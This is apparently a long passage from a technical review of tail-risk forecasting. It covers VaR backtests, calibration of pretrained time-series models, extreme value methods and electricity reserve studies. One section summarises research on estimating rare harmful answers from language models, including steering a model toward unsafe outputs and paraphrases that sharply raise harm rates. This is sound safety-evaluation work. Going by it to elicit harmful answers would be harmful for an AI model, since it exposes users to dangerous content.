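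The count can be right even when all the exceedances come in one week. Christoffersen's test, from 1998, checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one. Let n₀₁ be the number of times that a day without an exceedance precedes a day with one, and define n₀₀, n₁₀ and n₁₁ in the same way. The rate after a quiet day is π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁), the rate after an exceedance is π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁), and π is now the overall rate across these pairs of days. The test computes

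LR = −2 ln { [(1 − π)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) × π^(n₀₁ + n₁₁)] / [(1 − π₀₁)^n₀₀ × π₀₁^n₀₁ × (1 − π₁₁)^n₁₀ × π₁₁^n₁₁] }

and again compares the result with 3.84. Suppose a model has exactly the expected ten exceedances in 1,000 days. If one pair falls on consecutive days, the result is 3.0, which is acceptable. With two such pairs it is 9.0, which is strong evidence of clustering. Adding the Kupiec and Christoffersen results gives a combined test, and *Bayesian Analysis of Value-at-Risk with Product Partition Models* (2008) rejects a model when the sum is above 5.99.

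Christoffersen's test only compares neighbouring days, so it would miss a demand model that fails every Monday. Over 250 days at the 99% level, it also has little data to use, because two or three exceedances seldom include even two on consecutive days.

Since exceedances are scarce, one way to gain power is to test at a lower level. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) found in one set of simulations that tests of 95% expected shortfall needed considerably smaller samples than tests of 99% expected shortfall, because about five times as many losses exceed the VaR at 95%. But when the losses followed Student's t distribution, the 95% test needed larger samples. A model that assumes normal losses is only slightly wrong at 95% and much more so at 99%, so its error was harder to detect at 95% despite the extra data.

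Kratz and colleagues test several levels at once instead. With four levels (97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%), 1,000 days should have 6.25 losses in each of the three bands between levels and 6.25 above the highest. Suppose the actual counts are 3, 4, 4 and 14. The total is 25, exactly the number expected above the 97.5% level, so Kupiec's test at that level does not reject the model. Pearson's test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the bands and gets 12.9, well above its limit of 9.5. In Kratz and colleagues' simulations, tests with at least four levels were much better than a single count at detecting models with the wrong tail. Testing more levels needs no more data and only slightly more arithmetic.

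### Tail quantiles from pretrained forecasting models

Time-series foundation models are large networks, pretrained on many kinds of series, that can forecast a new series without further training. Many also forecast quantiles. Because they learn from millions of other series, they can give a 99% quantile for a series with only 100 past values, but checking that quantile still requires exceedances in the series itself.

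Some of these models don't forecast a 99% quantile. *$t_0$* (2026) introduces a model that forecasts five quantiles between 10% and 90%. If a user asks for the 99% quantile, the released software returns the 90% one. On GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark, this "99%" quantile covered only 89.3% of outcomes. A reserve based on it would fall short in about 940 hours a year instead of 88. TiRex, another pretrained model, has the same limitation. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) warned in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that extrapolating from such levels to the 1% or 99% quantile is unreliable without retraining.

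Three other methods came much closer to 99% coverage, though outcomes still exceeded their quantiles 1.6 to 2.4 times as often as intended. Attaching exponential tails to the five quantiles raised the coverage in *$t_0$* to 98.4% without retraining. On a smaller set of twelve tasks, Chronos-2, which learned the 99% quantile directly, also covered 98.4%. Toto, which estimates the quantile from 256 random samples, covered 97.6%. Toto also has the original problem of too few observations in the tail, since 256 samples leave fewer than three beyond the 99% quantile.

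*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared 14 such models on GIFT-Eval and checked the tails of four of them on 42 data sets. The table shows the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the share of outcomes below each quantile and the stated level. The differences are averaged over forecast steps and data sets.

| Stated level | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5-Small | Sundial-Base |
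|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

Sundial's 99% quantile is unusable as a safety margin, because a gap of 12.8 points means outcomes exceeded it 12% to 14% of the time. According to the study, the errors of Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 shrink towards the tails. That is true in percentage points but misleading for anyone sizing a reserve. Chronos-2's error of 4.6 points at the 90% level is about half of the 10% of outcomes that should lie beyond the quantile, while its error of 1.1 points at the 99% level is larger than the entire 1% that should.

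Part of that 1.1 is noise. The smallest data sets have about 50 forecasts for each step. With 50 independent outcomes, even a perfect 99% quantile would have an average error of 1.2 points, since the share of outcomes below it can only be 100%, 98%, 96% and so on. With 1,000 outcomes, the average error would be 0.25 points. The benchmark can therefore be used to identify a bad model like Sundial, but it is much less useful for judging whether the better ones are good enough at 99%.

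Past forecasts can help correct the levels. If a model's 99% quantile covered only 95% of past outcomes, a user can look for a higher level that did cover 99%. The study fitted such corrections on the earliest fifth of the forecasts and tested them on the rest. Across the four models, isotonic recalibration reduced the average error at the 99% level from 5.3 to 1.7 points, which is still large next to a 1% tail. The correction also has to be fitted on the tail levels. When the study fitted it only on levels from 10% to 90%, the error at 99% doubled to 10.6 points. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that continues beyond those levels, kept it to 2.7 points.

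Correct overall coverage can also hide errors in particular conditions, as it did for the single reserve in calm and windy hours. On traffic speeds recorded every five minutes, Chronos-T5-Small's 90% quantile should have been too low 10% of the time, but it was too low 29% of the time when the model predicted congestion and 4% when the model predicted fast traffic. A correction that treats all forecasts alike can't remove this pattern. Correcting congested periods separately could, but it would leave even fewer exceedances for estimating the correction.

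An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. It found five pretrained models better calibrated than two older methods, but it checked the tails only at the 10% and 90% quantiles. It suggests that future work test levels such as 0.1% and 99.9%. Some of its own data would be far too short for this. The heart-rate data have 1,800 overlapping forecasts from six recordings, so at any one forecast step fewer than two outcomes should lie above the 99.9% quantile.

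## Whether errors larger than any yet seen can be estimated

Sorting past errors can't produce a quantile beyond the largest of them. With 1,000 errors, that rules out anything much above the 99.9% level, yet some European regions size their reserves at 99.99%. To estimate a higher quantile, an analyst has to assume how the tail continues past the data. Extreme value theory gives a reason to prefer one family of curves, but forecasters disagree about how far to trust it.

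### The shape that tails settle into

The usual method, peaks over threshold, ignores ordinary errors. The analyst picks a high threshold, u, and keeps only the excesses, the amounts by which errors exceed it. With a threshold of 10 megawatts, an error of 14 has an excess of 4. For nearly all the distributions that statisticians use, the excesses come closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

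P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, is in megawatts, and the shape, ξ, has no unit. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with a tail index of 1/ξ, so an index of 3 corresponds to a shape of one third. With a negative ξ, the tail ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold, which suits errors with a physical limit, such as those in forecasts of a wind farm's output.

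Exponential and power-law tails fit the formula exactly. An exponential distribution is memoryless, so its excesses are also exponential. In a power-law tail, an error above u has probability (1 + y/u)^(−κ) of also exceeding u + y, which is the formula with ξ = 1/κ and σ = u/κ.

For other distributions, the argument depends on what happens as the threshold rises. If the excesses over u follow a generalised Pareto distribution, so do the excesses over a higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a new scale of σ + ξ(v − u). No other family of distributions keeps its form in this way. If the excesses settle into some shape as the threshold rises, that shape must also keep its form, because otherwise raising the threshold again would change it, so it must be generalised Pareto.

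The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be. It also assumes that errors not yet seen come from the same distribution as those in the record, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

### A worked case

If k of n errors exceed the threshold, the error VaR at level p is

VaR = u + (σ/ξ) × [(k / (n(1 − p)))^ξ − 1]

or u + σ ln(k / (n(1 − p))) when ξ is 0. The expected shortfall adds the average excess over the VaR, and is finite only if ξ is below 1:

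ES = VaR + (σ + ξ(VaR − u)) / (1 − ξ)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 errors exceed 10 megawatts and the scale is 3. At the 99.9% level, k / (n(1 − p)) is 50, so with a shape of 0.2 the VaR is 10 + 15 × (50^0.2 − 1), or 27.8 megawatts. The table shows the results for three shapes.

| Shape | VaR, 99% | VaR, 99.9% | VaR, 99.99% | ES, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8 | 21.7 | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| 0.2 | 15.7 | 27.8 | 47.0 | 36.0 |
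| 0.4 | 16.8 | 38.4 | 92.6 | 62.3 |

The shape of the tail hardly affects the estimate at the 99% level, where the record still has about ten larger errors, but it changes the estimate at 99.99% by a factor of more than three.

Unfortunately the shape is the hardest part to estimate. A quick method uses the mean, m, and the standard deviation, s, of the excesses:

ξ = (1 − m²/s²) / 2 and σ = m(1 − ξ)

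A mean of 3.75 and a standard deviation of 4.84 give a shape of 0.2 and a scale of 3. Most analysts use maximum likelihood instead, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. The standard error of the shape is then about (1 + ξ)/√k, where ξ is the shape and k is the number of excesses, or 0.17 for 50 excesses. A 95% interval around 0.2 runs from −0.13 to 0.53, so we can't rule out any row of the table, or even a negative shape, which would give the tail an end point. The 99.9% VaR of 27.8 has a standard error of about 5 megawatts. These figures assume independent errors, and if the 50 excesses come from ten bad spells, the uncertainty is roughly twice as large.

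The estimate of the shape parameter improves slowly with more data. Reducing its standard error to 0.05 takes 576 independent excesses. If excesses make up 5% of all errors, that requires a record of about 11,500 errors.

### Where the tail begins

A lower threshold provides more excesses, which reduces the random error in the estimate. But it also brings in ordinary forecast errors that don't follow the tail's shape, and these bias the estimate. Statisticians call this the bias–variance trade-off.

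If 1,000 signed errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, the true 99.9% quantile is 309 megawatts. An analyst who fits an exponential tail above 100 megawatts has about 159 excesses and can estimate the scale with a standard error of about 7%, but the extrapolated quantile averages about 366 megawatts. Raising the threshold to 200 megawatts brings that average down to about 317, but leaves only about 23 excesses and increases the standard error of the scale to 19%. Estimating the tail's shape as well as its scale would remove some of the bias but add more random error.

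Analysts often plot the average excess against the threshold to help choose one. For a generalised Pareto tail this plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the analyst looks for the point where it straightens. The right-hand end of the plot depends on a handful of errors and is erratic, so two careful people can choose different thresholds, and it helps to try several. If the 99.9% VaR moves from 28 to 40 when the threshold moves from 10 to 12, the data don't support an estimate at the 99.9% level.

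### Two studies of electricity demand

In *Risk Adjusted Forecasting of Electric Power Load*, Shenoy and Gorinevsky estimated the margin a US utility should add to its demand forecast so that demand exceeds the total in only one hour a year. They had 38,070 hours of data, a little over four years, with an average load of 1.6 gigawatts. They fitted a regression on temperature, the calendar and the previous day's load, and treated errors more than four standard deviations above the forecast as the tail. They then fitted an exponential curve to that tail on a logarithmic scale, which becomes a power law in gigawatts. The margin averaged 0.58 gigawatts, about 50% more than the 0.39 that a normal distribution gives.

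They also calculate that, if the long-tailed model is right, demand would exceed the smaller margin in about 16 hours a year. Their published parameters give only about five hours, but that is far more than one, so the conclusion that a normal tail is too thin still holds.

The study is a weak test of extrapolation, though. One hour a year corresponds to about four hours in the record, so the margin lies inside the data and could have been found by simple sorting. According to the published parameters, only about 15 hours lay above the threshold. Shenoy and Gorinevsky also fitted and checked the tail on the same data, and they used actual temperatures, whereas a real day-ahead forecast would need predicted ones.

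Browell and Fasiolo (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, went further into the tail. They forecast half-hourly net load, here consumption minus local generation, in 14 British regions, using data from 2014 to 2017 for development and keeping 2018 for the final test. For the middle of the distribution they used quantile regression, which fits each quantile directly to the data. Cross-validation showed that it was becoming unreliable at the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles in most regions, and at 5% and 95% in four. Beyond those points they used generalised Pareto tails.

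Quantile regression alone failed the calibration check beyond the 1% and 99% quantiles in every region, but the forecasts with Pareto tails were consistent with correct calibration. Browell and Fasiolo tried two versions of these tails. The first had a fixed scale. In the second, the scale depended on wind speed, sunshine and expected net load, while the shape stayed constant. In one region with a lot of solar power, the second version led to less reserve in the early hours and more around midday. The table shows how much it changed the total reserve compared with fixed tails.

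| Share of half-hours beyond the reserve | Reserve for unexpectedly low net load | Reserve for unexpectedly high net load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | −3.2% | −0.8% |
| 0.1% | −9.1% | −3.2% |
| 0.05% | −13.9% | −5.3% |
| 0.01% | −24.6% | −10.8% |

Browell and Fasiolo call the reserve in the middle column "upward", although operators normally respond to unexpectedly low net load by turning generation down. The flexible version saves reserve overall, but in the middle column it needed more than the fixed one in 19% to 44% of half-hours, which suggests that a fixed tail leaves the grid with too little reserve at those times.

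The largest savings come at the levels with the least evidence. At 0.01%, errors exceed the reserve in fewer than two half-hours per region each year, and in only about nine over the full five years, which is too few for a calibration check to be very informative. The study is good evidence that Pareto tails work at about 0.1% to 1%, where quantile regression has just stopped working, but it is much less certain whether the 24.6% saving is safe.

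### Rare harmful answers from language models

Developers of language models face a more extreme version of the same problem. They may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. The tail quantity here is the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, rather than the size of a forecast error. Because a model's answers are partly random, it may refuse a query 999 times and answer it on the thousandth.

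In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the highest such probability, p, among many queries by using a small sample of them. They converted each probability in the sample to a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores. They plotted the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, fitted a straight line to the ten points and extended it. A straight line on this plot corresponds to an exponential tail, so the method in effect fixes the shape ξ at 0 for the scores.

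Suppose the line shows that one query in 100 scores above −2.3 and one in 1,000 above −1.9. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.4 to the highest score. These scores mean that the worst query in 100 draws a harmful answer about 0.005% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 about 0.1%. By extrapolation, the worst in 100,000 would do so about 5% of the time, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

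The method was tested on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. A log-normal curve fitted to all the scores did worse and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line through the top ten scores.

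A factor of ten is a generous target, yet the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were very small, so an error of that size may not matter in practice. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers and counted any that contained a key term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

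Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated those full-answer probabilities by steering a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, sampling from the copy, and correcting for the steering. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

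They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were reliable. But the test was easy. They split 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests at random, 30% for estimation and 70% for checking, so the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and consisted largely of the same requests, reworded. More worryingly, they found that wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one model, paraphrasing a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised that probability from about one in a million to 19%.

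### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of this extrapolation come from. When the fit set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in use, they show that approximately

forecast − actual highest score = noise + curvature − gap

The noise comes from fitting a line to only ten points and from the randomness of the maximum itself. Apart from its scale, the noise has the same distribution for every model, and with ten points it tends to make forecasts slightly too high. The curvature term appears when the tail isn't straight. The line is too low if scores rise faster and faster as queries get rarer, and too high if they level off.

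Extrapolating from test scores can fail badly when the test contains none of the queries that cause the largest errors. Suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual type that the model handles badly. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing none of these, while 90,000 queries would contain about nine. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and carry no information about the unusual ones. Fitting a better curve to those scores doesn't help, because the curve still describes only ordinary queries.

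The forecasts did fail in this direction on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from a public collection of user conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found underestimates in a minority of cases. One likely reason is that they generated their queries for each substance with a single procedure, which leaves less room for rare types of query than real conversations do.

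Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small sample and a large one, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In a simulated maze with traps it cut the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for a higher score did equally well. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The method needs a training set large enough to contain the rare inputs, so it can't protect against a type of failure if nobody has collected examples of it.

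### Predicting severe mistakes from mild ones

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, borrowed a law from seismology to study factual mistakes. Small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones, and the logarithm of the count falls in a nearly straight line as the magnitude, m, rises:

log₁₀(number of events of at least size m) = a − b × m

Wang used language models as judges to score the answers of 21 other language models to 10,000 questions, from 0 (correct) to 4 (pure fabrication). Wang then fit the slope b to each model's mistakes on easy questions and used it to predict how many severe mistakes, scored 3 or higher, the model would make on hard questions. The average slope on easy questions was 0.92, which implies about 14 mistakes scored 3 or higher for every 1,000 scored 1 or higher.

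The predicted count was too low for 17 of the 21 models, too high for none, and within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for the other four. Before the experiment, Wang had set a target of 65% of models within that range, but only 19% were. The predictions were slightly better at ranking the models, with a rank correlation of 0.44 between predicted and actual counts.

The predictions were too low because hard questions produced more mistakes at every level of severity, and the results on easy questions couldn't show how many more. The tail's slope averaged 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, a difference that alone would have made the predictions slightly too high. Similarly, if a demand forecaster estimated winter errors from summer data, the reserve could still be too small even if the tail kept its shape. Since the scale stops at 4, the experiment also can't show whether extrapolation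 works for errors without an upper limit.

### The case against extrapolation

Makridakis and Taleb argued in 2009 that people are wrong to believe they can reliably assess uncertainty, especially the risk of large errors. If they are right, a 99.99% error VaR is worse than no figure, because it gives an operator false confidence.

The worked case gives them a good deal of support even when conditions don't change. Fifty excesses were too few to distinguish a 99.99% VaR of 29 megawatts from one of 93 megawatts. Collecting more errors helps, but conditions may well have changed by the time the record is long enough.

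Events missing from the record are a bigger problem. Suppose a storm strikes once in 20 years, lasts 72 hours, and pushes the error above 47 megawatts in half of those hours. That is 36 of the 175,200 hours in 20 years, or 0.02%. In the worked case with a shape of 0.2, ordinary errors exceed 47 megawatts 0.01% of the time, so the storm triples the true rate. A record of 1,000 hours would almost certainly miss it, and the fitted tail would pass every check. The storm has much less effect at the 99.9% level, where 36 hours add only about a fifth to the 0.1% that the operator already accepts.

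Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument from real events. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, well-calibrated models of electricity demand made errors several times their usual size because consumption patterns changed for months. They object to calling such cases tail events because the process itself changed. They also don't expect larger training sets to solve the problem. A model trained on every past disaster may have learned only those, and its performance on them is no evidence of how well it will forecast during the next one.

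The best reply to the sceptics is that the alternatives also extrapolate, but their assumptions are less explicit. An operator has to hold some reserve. Using the largest error on record assumes that nothing worse will happen, and multiplying the standard deviation by 3.09 assumes a normal tail. For the US utility, the normal tail gave a margin one-third smaller than the long tail did. For language models, the log-normal curve underestimated the risk about twice as often as the straight line did. A generalised Pareto fit at least comes with an interval that shows how uncertain the estimate is, if the analyst reports it.

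That reply works for modest extrapolation under stable conditions, and the British results support it there. The reply doesn't answer the point about missing events. The toxic prompts and the hard questions were both unlike the inputs used for the fit, and the forecasts for both were almost always too low.

### Constructing the failure instead

If the record lacks the failures that matter, an analyst can create synthetic ones. Critics object that these are less realistic than historical failures. Zhao and colleagues answer that a scenario is valid if it reproduces the structure of a real failure, such as a demand surge that coincides with sensor outages, and that real failures are too scarce to test a model thoroughly. Developers of self-driving cars already use generated scenarios for this reason. The answer is reasonable, but the analyst still has to know what structure the next failure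 will have. Few people in 2019, for example, would have thought to test a demand model on a lockdown.

*TS-Fault* describes such tests using four types of fault, each at five strengths. Two types corrupt only the readings, with a brief spike at the wrong time or a broken relationship between variables. The other two alter the process itself. In one, the series switches to a new pattern while data go missing, and in the other, a faulty sensor disrupts everything downstream.

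Corrupted readings raised the typical error by less than 4%, and the ranking of the 21 models barely changed. All 884 cases in which the error grew at least tenfold came from changes to the process, where the models' ranking on clean data did not predict their ranking under faults. When the pattern changed suddenly, the error grew at least tenfold in 86% of combinations of model, data set and fault strength. An analysis of past errors from a quiet period would not have revealed this.

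The benchmark places each fault where forecasts depend on the data most, so its results are closer to a worst case than to a typical one. More importantly, it alters only the input. The "true" future always continues the original series, even after the input has switched to a new pattern. A model that follows the switch therefore scores very badly, while one that hardly reacts to recent data looks robust. During a lockdown, the model that followed the switch would have done better, because demand did follow the new pattern. The test measures resistance to misleading data, which is useful for an operator with unreliable sensors, but it doesn't measure how well a model forecasts after a real change.

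### Putting a frequency on a scenario

A scenario test can establish how large a model's error would be under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. Tail extrapolation estimates how often large errors occur, but only under conditions like those in the record. An operator who needs a reserve that covers 99.9% of hours can mostly rely on a long record and a fitted tail. At 99.99%, events like the 20-year storm can make up most of the risk, so the operator needs both methods.

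The chance of exceeding a reserve in any given hour is then

P = (1 − w) × P(exceeded in ordinary hours) + w × P(exceeded in the scenario)

where w is the share of hours that the scenario takes up. For the storm, w is 72 / 175,200, or 0.04%. The fitted tail supplies the probability for ordinary hours, and the stress test supplies the one for the scenario. For a reserve of 47 megawatts these are 0.01% and 50%, which gives the total of 0.03%.

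The remaining number, w, needs a source other than the forecast errors. Weather often has one, because temperature records go back many decades further than any forecasting model's errors. An analyst can count the cold spells of a given severity since 1950 even if the model has run for only three years. Lockdowns have no comparable record, so the analyst can report how large the error would be but has to leave the frequency to judgement.

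## Whether a tail measure can be gamed

Developers tune and choose models using the measure on which their forecasts will be judged. A model can then reach a lower error VaR by predicting the rare bad days better, or simply by shifting its forecasts in a way that lowers the measure. Such a shift is a kind of gaming, but it can happen unintentionally, because training or model selection can produce it.

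### What each measure rewards

If a forecaster knows the whole distribution of an outcome and has to give a single number, the best number depends on the measure.

MAE is lowest when the forecast is the median of the possible outcomes. Raising the forecast by one megawatt adds a megawatt to the absolute error if the outcome is below the forecast and removes one if the outcome is above it, so the two effects balance when half of the outcomes lie on each side. RMSE is lowest when the forecast is the mean, because the mean squared error equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean.

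If the error VaR at level α is r, the interval from r below the forecast to r above it holds at least a share α of the outcomes. The forecast with the smallest VaR is therefore the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds this share. For expected shortfall, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev adds r to 1/(1 − α) times the average amount by which the size of the error exceeds r, counting smaller errors as zero, and takes the r that minimizes this total. With r fixed, raising the forecast lowers the total as long as more outcomes lie above the interval than below it. At the best forecast the two shares are equal, so for a level of 99% the forecast lies midway between the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles of the outcome.

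All four answers are the same if the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, but they differ if it is lopsided, as it often is for sales and wind power. The table uses an exponentially distributed outcome with a mean of 1. Each column is a forecast that is best for one of the first four measures.

| Measure | Forecast 0.69 | Forecast 1.00 | Forecast 2.30 | Forecast 2.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
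| MAE | **0.69** | 0.74 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| RMSE | 1.05 | **1.00** | 1.64 | 1.93 |
| Error VaR, 99% | 3.91 | 3.61 | **2.30** | 2.65 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 4.91 | 4.61 | 3.30 | **3.15** |
| 99% quantile of the signed errors | 3.91 | 3.61 | 2.30 | 1.95 |

A forecaster can cut the 99% error VaR by 41% without learning anything more about the outcome, by moving the forecast from 0.69 to 2.30. This change more than doubles the MAE and makes the forecast too high nine times out of ten.

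The last row has no best forecast. Raising the forecast by one megawatt lowers the quantile of the signed errors by one megawatt, so this one-sided error VaR falls without limit. The other convention takes the quantile of the under-forecasts alone. Because an exponential distribution is memoryless, the remaining under-forecasts have the same distribution wherever the forecast is, and their 99% quantile stays at 4.61. As the forecast rises, this quantile would shrink for a normal outcome and grow for one with a power-law tail. This version is harder to game, but it also doesn't reflect that under-forecasts have become rarer.

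A wind forecaster can keep the maximum error to 50% of capacity or less by always forecasting 50% of capacity, whereas the largest errors at the Colorado plant were about 80%. Shifting all the forecasts by the same amount doesn't change the kurtosis, but adding random noise lowers it. If a developer added independent normal noise with the same variance as the errors, the kurtosis in the solar ramp example would fall from 7.7 to 4.2.

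### Smaller reserves from higher forecasts

Hong and Lee's study of California's electricity demand has a real example. They used 84,498 hourly records from November 2023 to November 2025, which cover the whole system and four areas within it. The models read the previous 240 hours and forecast the next 48. Hong and Lee first compared network designs by retraining them every 90 days and testing them on the days that followed. They then took four models that already used weather data, and compared three ways of training them on one fixed test period, for system-wide demand a day ahead:

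- squared error
- pinball loss on three quantiles (2.5%, 50% and 97.5%), with the median as the forecast
- the same loss with a penalty when the median is too high on average or too often

Their tail measure is the reserve, as a percentage of demand, that would cover 99.5% of under-forecasts. Bias is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive bias is an over-forecast. MAPE is the mean absolute percentage error. The last column is an addition to their figures and shows each model's reserve after removing the model's average bias.

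| Model and training | MAPE | Share of over-forecasts | Bias (MW) | Reserve | Reserve without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba, squared error | 4.42% | 57% | +244 | 16.28% | 17.3% |
| quantiles | 3.63% | 66% | +405 | 13.65% | 15.4% |
| quantiles and penalty | 3.86% | 69% | +508 | 12.75% | 15.0% |
| PowerMamba, squared error | 3.95% | 62% | +371 | 12.91% | 14.5% |
| quantiles | 4.19% | 65% | +480 | 13.65% | 15.7% |
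| quantiles and penalty | 9.01% | 94% | +2,027 | 7.42% | 16.2% |
| Mamba-ProbTSF, squared error | 4.26% | 55% | +177 | 14.86% | 15.6% |
| quantiles | 3.69% | 64% | +355 | 14.17% | 15.7% |
| quantiles and penalty | 3.84% | 36% | −326 | 17.45% | 16.0% |
| iTransformer, squared error | 9.34% | 49% | +109 | 28.70% | 29.2% |
| quantiles | 10.08% | 79% | +1,862 | 13.83% | 21.9% |
| quantiles and penalty | 5.04% | 62% | +456 | 15.18% | 17.2% |

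Training iTransformer on quantiles cut its reserve from 28.70% to 13.83% of demand but raised its bias from +109 to +1,862 MW, which Hong and Lee call "fake safety". Comparing the two changes requires expressing the bias as a percentage of demand. PowerMamba with the penalty over-forecast almost all the time, so its bias of 2,027 MW must be close to its mean absolute error, which was about 9% of demand. Average demand was therefore roughly 23,000 MW. The increase in iTransformer's bias was about 7.6% of demand, which accounts for about half of the fall in its reserve, and the other half was a genuine improvement.

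The same correction changes the comparison between S-Mamba and Mamba-ProbTSF, both trained with the penalty. Their MAPEs are almost identical, at 3.86% and 3.84%, but they need reserves of 12.75% and 17.45%. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that average error conceals the tail, because about three-quarters of it comes from bias, which an operator could remove by subtracting a constant. S-Mamba forecasts 508 MW too high on average and Mamba-ProbTSF 326 MW too low, a difference of 834 MW, or about 3.6% of demand. Without the biases, the reserves are 15.0% and 16.0%. PowerMamba has the smallest reserve in the table, at 7.42%, but once the bias is removed it needs a larger reserve than the version trained without the penalty.

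These corrected figures are rough because they assume that the reserve is a quantile of all signed errors and that a bias in megawatts is about the same percentage of demand in every hour. The quantile also depends on few errors. There are about 16,900 hours of data for the whole system, so if a fifth of them were test hours, about 17 errors would lie beyond the 99.5% quantile. With a tail index of 3, a reserve of 15% would then have a standard error of about 1.2 points even if the errors were independent, which is more than the one-point gap that remains between the two models. PowerMamba with the penalty would have about 210 under-forecasts in the test hours, so if the quantile uses only under-forecasts, only one error would lie beyond it.

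The quantile loss should not have raised the forecasts, because it weighted low and high quantiles equally and a well-fitted median should be too high only half the time. The upward shift was probably a fitting failure that the tail measure scored as a success. The penalty didn't reliably prevent the shift. It reduced iTransformer's bias to +456 MW, but S-Mamba's and PowerMamba's biases rose, and Mamba-ProbTSF's became negative.

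### Reporting the bias, and scoring the limit

Hong and Lee's remedy is to report the average bias and the share of over-forecasts next to the reserve and the MAPE. This is easy to do and would expose every case in their table, but it doesn't catch a model that shifts its forecasts only when large errors are likely. In the earlier example of calm and windy hours, the 95% quantile of the errors was 192 megawatts. Suppose a model raises its forecast by 82 megawatts in windy hours and lowers it by 82 in calm ones. The average bias is still zero and only 38% of forecasts are too high, yet the quantile falls to about 164. The shift does show up in the MAE, which rises from 80 to 111.

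A more thorough remedy is to apply the pinball loss to the upper limit, which is the sum of the forecast and the reserve. In the exponential example, a forecast of 0.69 with a reserve of 3.91 gives a limit of 4.6, and so does a forecast of 2.30 with a reserve of 2.30. Both get the same loss, so shifting megawatts between the forecast and the reserve doesn't improve the score. The calm-and-windy model would deservedly get a better score for its limit, because the limit now suits each kind of hour. If the operator also uses the central forecast, such as to schedule power stations, it can score that forecast separately with MAE or RMSE.

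### Matching the score to the request

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that asking for "a forecast" and then picking an error measure is not a meaningful test. The person asking should either announce the measure in advance or request a specific quantity, such as the mean or the 99% quantile, and use a scoring function that is consistent for it. A scoring function is consistent for a quantity if no report has a lower expected score than the quantity's true value. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and pinball loss for a quantile.

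Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show what goes wrong when forecasters don't know which error measure will be used. A statistician who knew the process always forecast the true mean, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides by the forecast. When the statistician knew that absolute error would be used and forecast the median instead, the statistician's average absolute error fell to 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

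By this standard, a forecaster who knows the forecast will be judged by its 99% error VaR and answers 2.30 isn't cheating. The answer is right for a user who only wants the narrowest symmetric margin around the forecast. It becomes a problem when the user also takes 2.30 to be a typical outcome.

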